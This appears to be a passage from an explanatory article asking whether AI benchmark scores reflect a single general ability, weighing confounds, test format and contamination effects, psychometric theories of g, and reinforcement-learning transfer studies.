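Training is a more plausible source of trade-offs. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to use a chat format scored 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor and 1.03 lower on the story-reasoning factor, although the second estimate was much less stable.

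### Nuisance or common cause

Kearns and Hardy et al. both find that the general factor increases with model size. Kearns sees this as a problem because a factor that tracks size may measure a design choice instead of an ability. But larger size may give models that ability.

Suppose every benchmark score depended on one general ability, and the computing power used in training completely determined that ability. Adjusting for computing power would then reduce every correlation to zero, even though the general ability existed. So a drop in the correlations after an adjustment doesn't by itself show whether the adjustment removed a distortion or the effect of general ability.

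Some evidence suggests that scale is a common cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that within some model families, the components Ruan and others used for their predictions rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Models in the same family usually have similar designs and training data, so the differences between them are more likely to come from scale.

Release date is a weaker candidate because time itself doesn't improve a model. The date stands in for everything that changed between older and newer models, including computing power, data and training methods. The trend contains real progress, so Zhu doesn't treat it as noise. But progress in two fields can have separate causes. If one team at a company improves its models' mathematics every year and another improves their visual reasoning, scores in the two fields will rise together without any shared ability.

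Leaked questions could also contribute to the trend, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on an old benchmark's questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tested for this with AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Models released after the contest did slightly better on it than their scores on another mathematics benchmark predicted. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 models), but the test could have missed a modest effect.

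An adjustment can also remove too little. Parameter count doesn't measure how much data a developer trained the model on, and a straight line doesn't fit a trend that speeds up or slows down. Some of the correlation that remained in these studies may therefore come from scale or date.

Psychologists have a similar problem with ageing. Many mental abilities decline in later life, so they correlate in a group of mixed ages whether or not the declines have a common cause. Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues (2014), in *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort*, instead followed people born in 1936 from age 70 to 73 and examined how changes in their different abilities were related. A comparable study of AI would follow each developer's successive models over the same period and test whether the developers whose models improved most in mathematics also made the largest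 gains in visual reasoning.

Whether to adjust depends on the question. Adjusting for release date makes sense when comparing correlations in models with those in people, because the human figures mostly come from people of similar ages or from tests normed by age. Adjusting for model size is less justified, since IQ tests aren't normed by brain size. Someone choosing between current models also needs to know how abilities correlate among models released around the same time.

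The adjustment removes the time trend, which we need to test whether AI abilities grow together, as Karpathy said human abilities do. We also need it to assess Patel's forecast that progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research. Because that forecast is about future models, a correlation across several years of models is useful for this purpose only if whatever raised both abilities continues to do so.

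## Check what each subscore measures

Even after adjusting for release date or model size, the correlations are between scores, not abilities. Two benchmarks may correlate because the abilities they test go together in AI models, or because both scores depend on something else, such as skill at multiple-choice questions. Noisy tests can also make closely related abilities look almost unrelated.

### Ability, shared influences and error

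Suppose that a model's score on test $j$, in standard deviations from the average, is

$$x_j = a_j A_j + s_j S + e_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the ability that the test should measure, $S$ is an influence that several tests share, and $e_j$ is random error. $A_j$ and $S$ each have a standard deviation of 1, and the three parts are unrelated to one another. If the abilities behind two tests correlate at $r_A$, the scores correlate at

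$$r_{12} = a_1 a_2\, r_A + s_1 s_2$$

A mathematics test and a law test could measure unrelated abilities ($r_A = 0$) and still have correlated scores. If both are multiple-choice, and 30% of the variance in each score comes from the same general skill at that format, the scores correlate at $s_1 s_2 = \sqrt{0.3} \times \sqrt{0.3} = 0.30$.

In the second example, two tests have no shared influence, but the abilities they measure correlate at 0.8. If each test has a reliability of 0.5, half of its score variance is random error, and the scores correlate at only $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. The score correlations in the two examples are similar, although the abilities are unrelated in the first and strongly related in the second.

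Correcting for reliability recovers the correlation of 0.8 in the noisy example but makes the estimate worse in the multiple-choice example. If 20% of each test's variance is random error, the correction raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.375, further from the true value of zero. Skill at a format isn't random, so it counts towards a test's reliability.

A narrow range of ability also lowers correlations. By the range formula given earlier, two tests that correlate at 0.73 in a varied group of models will correlate at about 0.40 in a group whose general ability is half as spread out. Ceilings have a similar effect. If every model gets 98% or 99% on a test, one or two questions decide the ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and had to exclude four of the benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the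 median one.

### Influences that benchmarks share

The answer format is the best-documented shared influence. Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure and with its scoring method: multiple choice, free responses that must match a fixed answer, or free responses graded by another language model. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they then used these labels to predict how strongly each pair would correlate. Sharing a format was a stronger predictor of high correlation (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). For instance, one multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice benchmarks than to free-response refusal benchmarks.

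One reason is that some models are better than others at exploiting the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. All the models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. The paper also tested models on the options without the question. Every reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) did better at this than every non-reasoning model. A skill that differs so consistently between models will raise the correlations among multiple-choice benchmarks.

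Showing the answer options can also hide differences between models. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options shown, so the larger models' advantage appeared mainly in free responses.

But a change of format can raise every model's score without changing the ranking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on the same 150 questions with and without answer options. All six scored higher with options, GPT-5 by about 15%, and their order stayed the same. Six models are too few to establish whether format affects rankings, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that the rankings of several models changed significantly when they had to write their own answers.

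Instruction following is another shared influence on scores. A model may know the answer but lose the mark because it writes a sentence where the scoring program expects a number. Desai and colleagues found such formatting problems on four free-response benchmarks. Their model rankings on those four had an average correlation of 0.25 with the rankings from an earlier project, HELM, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. These averages are rough because the projects had only three models in common. The correlation was probably lower on the four benchmarks because HELM showed the models worked examples, while Desai and colleagues gave them only instructions.

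Very weak models can fail even the easiest questions because they don't follow instructions well enough, according to the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Including such models in a sample raises the correlations between subscores, much as including people who are ill can in a human sample.

Test questions in the training data can raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks. If some developers' data contains questions from many benchmarks, their models will do better on all of them, and the correlations will rise. If their data contains questions from only one benchmark, its correlations with the others will fall.

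The evidence on how much this matters is mostly indirect. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tests how well three features unrelated to any particular ability predict which questions a model will get right: how uncommon the question is, how hard its answer is to guess, and how long a person would need to answer it. The score is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong, so random predictions would score 0.5.

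| Information used to predict GPT-4o's answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Commonness, guessability and length | 0.81 |
| Ratings of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge | 0.87 |
| All of the above | 0.88 |

The researchers interpret the role of commonness as a sign of contamination. But uncommon questions may also be harder, and the ratings estimate how likely a question is to appear in public sources, not whether it was in any model's training data. GPT-6 Astra's result on Epoch AI's research task, described earlier, is a more concrete example.

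Training aimed at benchmarks can make related tests look less related. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed considerably at first, but they agreed much more closely after the researchers gave every model some practice on each benchmark, starting with a single sample question. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in how familiar the models were with each kind of problem.

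These influences probably inflate the correlations between ability benchmarks but are unlikely to account for all of them. If the abilities were unrelated, shared influences would have to make up 73% of the variance in a typical score to produce the average correlation of 0.73 in the study of 591 models. None of the evidence above suggests an effect that large. A shared answer format also can't explain correlations between tests with different formats. After Krakauer removed the time trend, GSM8K, where models write their own answers, still correlated at 0.47 with a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

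### Scores that reflect a different ability

Kearns writes that if benchmarks measure what their labels suggest, tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with tests of other abilities.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly.

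Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are also hard to tell apart. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tested whether giving a model a separate ability level for each benchmark, instead of one level for both, predicted its answers better. Separate levels improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reasoning and a knowledge benchmark were therefore no more distinct than two reasoning benchmarks.

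This could mean that reasoning and knowledge are strongly correlated in models, that each kind of benchmark requires both, or that the method can't distinguish the two abilities. To rule out the last explanation, we need to know what the results would look like if the abilities were distinct.

### Simulate models with known abilities

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, did this for Humanity's Last Exam. The exam divides its questions into eight domains, such as mathematics, chemistry and the humanities, and people often treat the domain scores as measures of separate abilities. The researchers tested 29 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7, on the 513 multiple-choice questions that don't require images. They excluded the 85 questions that no model answered correctly and analyzed the remaining 428.

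They then simulated thousands of sets of results, each with 29 models and 428 questions of realistic difficulty. In some simulations, a single ability determined how well a model did in every domain. In others, each model had two or three abilities, each covering a group of domains, with correlations between abilities ranging from 0.9 down to 0. They ran the same analyses on the simulated results as on the real ones to see how often each analysis would detect separate abilities.

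The table shows detection rates for two of the four analyses. One checks whether questions from the same domain cluster together, meaning that the same models tend to get them right. The other checks whether models rank in the same order across domains. Where two figures appear, they are for simulations with two and three abilities.

| Correlation between simulated abilities | Detected by question clustering | Detected by domain rankings |
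|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single ability) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 37% / 33% | 13% / 14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26% / 31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50% / 56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% / 97% |

In the real results, domain labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. If there were only a single ability, they would explain 3.1% on average by chance, and the threshold for detecting separate abilities was 4.2%. So the questions did not cluster by domain. This analysis would almost certainly have detected separate abilities if they had correlated only as strongly as people's broad abilities do (0.52 to 0.66), but it could easily have missed abilities that correlated at 0.9.

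The result was different for the domain rankings. The median rank correlation between domains was 0.43, but much of the shortfall from 1 is noise, because some domains have very few questions (engineering has 18). Even if every domain measured the same ability, the correlation would be only 0.68. However, fewer than 1% of the simulations that assumed a single ability had a correlation as low as 0.43.

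Abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6 would explain these rankings but would also make the questions cluster by domain. The simulations probably left something out. They assumed that one ability determines performance on all of a domain's questions, whereas real models may have strengths that cut across domains, such as recalling obscure facts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the domain scores don't support claims about distinct abilities, though small differences between domains may exist.

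In another of their analyses, models' estimated ability in the four largest domains correlated with their overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. This is little evidence for or against a single ability, because simulation shows that the analysis would detect separate abilities correlated at 0.8 only about 20% of the time.

The questions make up about a fifth of the exam. All are multiple-choice, so the single dimension could partly reflect skill at eliminating options. The exam measures the strongest models least precisely. Only two or three of the 29 models were in the range where precision drops sharply, but newer models will be further into it. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether abilities diverge among the best models.

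### Disable part of a model

Correlations can't show which abilities a model uses to answer a question. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify them by damaging models and measuring which scores fell.

The researchers chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge recall, and used an AI model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers with relevant expertise checked a sample and matched the questions to the intended ability 92% of the time. For each ability, the researchers calculated which of the tested model's weights most affected its performance on those questions. They then set the top 1.024% to zero and ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks.

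They changed only the weights in the layers that process each piece of text separately. When they also removed weights from the layers that connect different parts of the text, the model became incoherent, and its score on GSM8K fell from 77% to about 10%.

The impact of an ability on a benchmark is the share of the model's above-chance performance that disappears:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{P - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

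$P$ is the original score. An impact of 0 means the damage did not change the score, and an impact of 1 means the score fell to the level of guessing. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

| Benchmark | Ability suggested by its label | Impact of that ability | Ability with the largest impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge (0.091) |
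| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning (0.033 each) |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | Quantitative reasoning (0.069) |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning (0.064) |
| Natural Questions Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning (0.094) |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones. For example, CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions Open are both often called knowledge tests, but of the ten abilities, inductive reasoning had the largest impact on CommonsenseQA and the smallest on Natural Questions Open.

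Some of these results probably reflect a problem with the method. It is hard to see why spatial reasoning would matter more than knowledge for answering factual questions, or why commonsense reasoning would tie for the smallest effect on CommonsenseQA. The questions in all ten sets have four options, so the weights that seem important for an ability may partly be weights for answering multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues report no comparison with damage to randomly chosen weights, which would show how much of each drop in score was specific to the ability.

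The published figures are also inconsistent. According to one table, disabling contextual recall (remembering details from a passage) lowered the score on Natural Questions Open from 17.9% to 12.0%, an impact of 0.33, but the main table lists the impact as 0.088. The study covered only three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the same approach might give different results for larger models.

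### Rate what each question demands

Researchers can also examine each test's questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, used GPT-4o to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each from 0 to 5. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists the scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five concern knowledge of different fields. The other two measure how uncommon a question is and how long it takes to answer.

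If a benchmark measured only logical reasoning, its questions would require varying amounts of logical reasoning, from low to high, and little of any other ability. Many benchmarks don't meet this standard. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* notes that it also requires specialized knowledge and metacognition, such as recognizing what one doesn't know. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, has only questions of medium difficulty. Such a narrow range can weaken correlations, because models well above that level all get similar scores, as do models well below it.

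A model can also look inconsistent because benchmarks differ in how much they demand. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another that requires more advanced logic, abstraction and knowledge. This gap isn't evidence that the model has two unrelated reasoning abilities.

The ratings do help predict performance. Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but this is probably the 0.88 in the earlier table, which isn't the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be correct 71% of the time.

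However, a rating describes what a question appears to require, and a model may answer it in some other way. For example, a model that has memorized the answer to a difficult logic puzzle doesn't need logic to solve it. The researchers' separate ratings for commonness and guessability only partly address this problem.

Most questions also require several abilities. To estimate a model's logical reasoning at level 3, the researchers used only questions rated 3 for logic and no higher than 3 on any other scale. This excludes a logic question that requires level-5 chemistry, but not one that requires level-3 chemistry. A model could fail the level-3 chemistry question because it is weak in chemistry and get a lower estimate for logic. If many questions require the same two abilities, those abilities can therefore appear correlated in models' profiles even if they are not.

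## Ask why the abilities rise together

Even if abilities, and not only test scores, are correlated across AI models, we wouldn't know why. One capacity could raise performance on everything, or many separate capacities could improve at the same time for different reasons.

The difference matters for forecasting, because abilities that only happen to improve together will no longer do so once developers stop working on one of them. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people for more than a century, and at least four of their explanations can account for a positive manifold.

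### A single cause

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy that some people have more of than others. In his first model, *g* was the only thing that linked one test to another. But *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) recounts that some groups of tests, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlated more strongly with one another than with the rest. Later models therefore added factors for such groups and kept *g* as the most general factor.

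Modern supporters of *g* don't necessarily think of it as an ability people use when they take a test. Arthur Jensen, one of the best known, suggested that it reflects the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck emphasized how efficiently neurons transmit signals. Jensen compared the brain's functions to two electric motors running off the same battery. The motors share no parts, and breaking one doesn't affect the other, but both slow at the same rate as the battery runs down. Abilities can therefore have a common cause even though a brain injury can destroy just one of them.

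Nobody has identified a shared cause that makes people's abilities rise together. One promising candidate is the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects different regions, but Kovacs and Conway note that it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*.

### Many small elements

Thomson showed in 1916 that imaginary tests with no general factor could produce almost exactly the pattern of correlations that Spearman had taken as evidence for one. Suppose that the mind has $N$ small elements that vary independently and equally between people, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If one test uses a random share $p$ of the elements and another uses a random share $q$, they have about $pqN$ elements in common, and their correlation is

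$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives this derivation. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and a vocabulary test uses 640 of them, a puzzle test 360 and a memory test 250.

| Pair of tests | Elements in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 230 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 160 | 0.40 |
| Puzzles and memory | 90 | 0.30 |

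A single general factor would produce exactly the same correlations if each test's loading were the square root of the share of elements it uses, which gives loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. It is therefore impossible to tell from the correlations which explanation is correct.

If every test uses the same share of the elements, the correlation between any two tests equals that share. To match the human average of 0.475, a typical test would have to use almost half the elements. The tests could correlate this much even if almost no element were common to all of them. With ten tests, each element would have a 0.06% chance of being in every one, so we would expect fewer than one of the 1,000 elements to be in all ten. To match the average correlation of 0.73 in the study of 591 language models, a typical benchmark would have to use 73% of the elements.

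Jensen and Eysenck raised three objections to this theory. Some narrow tests load highly on *g*, although they seem to need few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards should use many of the same elements, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Damage to the elements behind one ability should weaken every ability that shares them, but some brain injuries have very specific effects. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) doubt that all the findings behind these objections are robust.

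Tredoux objects that the theory assumes the general ability it is supposed to replace. Any element can help with any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and the share of elements that a test uses amounts to its loading on *g*. The arithmetic supports this, since a person's total across all 1,000 elements correlates with each test at exactly that test's loading. But the total is only a sum, so improving one element would help only with the tests that use it, while a faster brain would help with all of them.

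### Is the general factor a by-product of test design?

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi used Thomson's theory to attack the evidence for *g*. Positive correlations among all the tests guarantee a general factor, whatever caused them, and this factor will often look large. Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

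Shalizi also simulated 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. In the simulated scores of 1,000 people, one factor described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test gave no evidence that a second was needed. But over 1,000 repetitions with new tests, one factor described an average of 29% of the variance, below the 40–50% typical of people's intelligence tests.

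The second part of the argument is that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the existing ones, and then cite the correlation as evidence for *g*. This selection can strengthen the factor. In one of Shalizi's random tables, dropping the test that fitted worst raised the factor's share from 56% to 68%. Shalizi concludes that the correlation isn't evidence for *g*, though *g* may still be real.

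Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that many psychologists have tried to build tests of independent abilities and failed. The developers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery considered *g* a statistical artefact and designed their 29 subtests to measure nine broad abilities. All the subtests still correlated positively with one another, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73. The Cognitive Assessment System, based on a theory that rejects *g*, also produced a large general factor, which was statistically indistinguishable from the one in a later Woodcock-Johnson battery.

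Dalliard's best example is a study of twins reared apart and their relatives, who took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations were positive, including those between tests from different batteries, which the test designers could not have arranged to correlate. The psychologist J. P. Guilford reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse tests were indistinguishable from zero, but his participants were mostly university students, whose range of ability is narrow. After a later analysis corrected for this and other distortions, all the correlations were positive.

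This is good evidence against the claim that test designers created the positive manifold, though selection may still make it look tidier than it is. It doesn't refute Thomson's explanation. Dalliard argues that if tests merely sampled elements, different batteries should have different general factors, whereas the factors from the three batteries in the twin study were statistically indistinguishable. But if all the tests sample at random from one large pool, the formula $\sqrt{pq}$ applies across batteries as well as within them, so the general factors would match too.

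Dalliard also makes a more modest point, which doesn't depend on the origin of *g*. Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, yet people really do differ in height. Similarly, a general factor could be a sum of many elements and still predict how well people do at school and work. Shalizi accepts that IQ scores have some predictive power. Whether *g* is a cause or a sum may not matter much for predicting a person's exam results, but it matters a lot for predicting what will happen when someone trains one ability.

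### Abilities that help one another

Thomson and Spearman both treated abilities as fixed. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed instead that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. They call this mutualism and borrow the mathematics from ecology, where species in a lake can help one another flourish. If $x_i$ is a person's level on ability $i$, it grows at the rate

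$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ability's growth speed, $K_i$ is the level it would reach without help, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were uncorrelated. When the abilities did not help one another, their final levels were uncorrelated. When each ability slightly helped every other one grow ($M_{ij} = 0.05$), the correlations were all close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. The result hardly changed when about 5% of the links were negative, so that one ability slowed another's growth.

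We can check the figure of 0.5 by solving the equations. With 16 abilities and equal help of 0.05, each ability's final level is proportional to

$$K_i + 0.2\sum_{j=1}^{16} K_j$$

The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so it acts like a general factor, and the correlation between any two abilities is 0.51. But the sum doesn't correspond to any one thing in the brain. One person may have a high sum because of an excellent memory, and another because of a talent for language.

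Unlike the other theories, mutualism predicts that a person who is ahead in one ability will later improve faster in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit and others, 2017) tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a model based on *g*. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

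Nobody experimentally improved the participants' vocabulary or reasoning, so something else, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both kinds of gain. The researcher Gilles Gignac has also objected that mutualism should make the correlations grow throughout childhood, but *g* seems to be stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute the premise of that objection.

### A shared bottleneck

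Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's, but it gives a special role to executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Most tests require these, and each test also requires processes specific to its field, such as visualizing a shape. A person needs both kinds to get a question right, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

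Suppose a person's chance of solving a spatial puzzle is their chance of managing its executive demands times their chance of managing its spatial demands. The table shows the result for people who differ in both.

| | Spatial demands: 50% chance | Spatial demands: 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive demands: 90% chance** | 45% | 81% |
| **Executive demands: 30% chance** | 15% | 27% |

Good spatial ability adds 36 percentage points for someone with strong executive processes but only 12 for someone with weak ones. People with weak executive processes will therefore tend to do badly on every kind of test, whatever their other talents. The theory also predicts that tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability, as Spearman suspected.

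Kovacs and Conway think *g* results from the correlations between abilities rather than causing them, much as socioeconomic status summarizes a person's income and education but does not produce them. Their best evidence is that simple mental tasks each correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, while measures of working memory, which depend heavily on executive processes, correlate at up to 0.80. In a reply, *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* suggests that *g* may be such a summary in biology but is probably still a real trait in psychology.

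Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues think a common cause, overlapping processes and mutualism could all contribute to the correlations. They also show that if every ability helps every other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a general factor with equal loadings. Larger samples of test scores can't distinguish the two explanations in that case, so researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

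### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

A fifth explanation, that a shared environment improves separate abilities together, receives less attention in research on people but could be important for AI. Shalizi imagines three abilities that depend on separate parts of the brain and separate genes, so training one does nothing for the others. They could still correlate because good nutrition and good schools help all three. The general factor would then measure the quality of a child's environment.

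Developers shape an AI model's abilities, much as the environment shapes a person's. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only increase that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do everything.

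AI has at times resembled each world. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, could do nothing else. But early large language models, trained only to predict the next piece of text, outperformed specialized systems at many language tasks they hadn't been trained for.

To look for an explanation, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only about as large as chance could produce. Its weights were positive for benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, for instance by operating a computer, and negative for visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems.

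The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component was named "Claudiness". Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding and other work by agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because skill at agents' work had not produced equal skill at mathematics.

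The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Versions of Claude probably share much of their training, so five of them are closer to one observation than to five. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks. The analysis filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the resemblance between models from one company.

The second component, Claudiness, describes the shape of a model's profile and is independent of its overall level, so GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini can both score near the bottom on it. Spearman's model allows for such differences, because every test has a specific part as well as a general one. Claudiness is therefore evidence against an extreme version of the deep world, in which developers can improve only the one general ability. It doesn't show how much of the first component comes from separate investments.

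Developers' spending may be better evidence. Developers have invested heavily in training tasks for particular industries, which would be wasteful if every ability improved together. But they could also be doing this because specialized training carries over well to other tasks.

### Shared design and shared computation

Some people expect a general factor in humans but not in AI because human brains all have roughly the same design. Almost everyone can see, remember last week, use language and control their hands, but an AI system can lack any of these abilities. A language model may have no lasting memory, and a self-driving car can't answer a law question, so it makes little sense to ask which is more intelligent.

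This argument explains the evenness of human abilities better than the correlations between them. A feature that everyone has to the same degree can't make some people better than others at many tests. But a shared design does remove one source of low correlations. If half the models in a sample can't process images, their scores on visual tests will be near zero however good they are at mathematics.

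The usual reply is that the common cause must be something that varies. Each person's brain uses similar neurons throughout, but neurons may work slightly better in some people than in others, which would affect all of a person's abilities. In AI, the common cause could be the amounts of computation and data that go into a model. Model size and release date, which partly reflect these amounts, account for some but not all of the correlation between benchmarks. The leading language models are also much more like one another than like a self-driving car, so the objection about design applies less to them.

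Computation, which is not itself an ability, could increase one underlying ability or improve many separate skills, each learned from its own portion of the training data. The correlations would be high in both cases.

### Train one ability and measure the others

Researchers can improve one ability in an AI model and see what happens to the rest, which is difficult to do with people. In the deep world the other abilities should improve too, and in the contingent world they should stay the same.

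Most of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, often in mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. In only some of them had their gains in mathematics carried over to other kinds of reasoning and to tasks that need little reasoning. The models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so the comparison can't show why.

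In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, training two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. For example, Qwen's success rate on the puzzle task BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help with everything else.

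Cheng and colleagues think this kind of training mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after the mathematics training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But in about 13% of its attempts, the trained model used a strategy that the original model had not used in any of its 16 attempts at that question.

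They also built a simplified mathematical model in which all tasks draw on one library of strategies. Suppose an AI model chooses strategies A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time on some new type of question, and mathematics training favours A and B. In the limiting case, training eliminates C and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, so their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. If only B works on the new questions, and the AI model always carries it out correctly, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, its success rate falls from 20% to zero.

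The library resembles Thomson's pool of elements, except that strengthening one strategy makes the model less likely to use others, so progress in one field can worsen performance in another. In Thomson's theory, strengthening an element can only help the tests that use it. The effect of training also depends on how likely the model was to use each strategy beforehand, which may be why identical training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma.

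Some fields benefit more than others from training elsewhere. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in six fields. Mathematics, code and science improved substantially from training in other fields, whereas logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly from training in the same field. The paper attributes this to the models' initial training on text, where they have already learned a great deal about mathematics, code and science that reinforcement learning in almost any field helps them use. Training on an even mixture of all six fields improved reasoning generally, with little sign that training in one field hurt performance in another.

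These results fall between Epoch AI's two worlds. Training in one field often helps in others, so the abilities aren't completely separate. But the effects are uneven and sometimes negative, so developers can clearly do more than raise one general ability. The improvement in code mildly supports Patel's forecast that progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research. However, none of the six fields was AI research, and success in mathematics did not reliably predict success elsewhere in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

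Weak transfer alone doesn't rule out a common cause. Dalliard cites a 2013 review which found that training people's working memory improved the trained skills for a short time but didn't improve other abilities. Yet people's abilities still correlate. In Spearman's model, practice may raise only the part of a score that is specific to one test and leave *g* unchanged. Likewise, brief mathematics training might improve skills specific to mathematics, while most of a model's general ability comes from its much longer initial training.

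### Follow a model through training or give it an unfamiliar task

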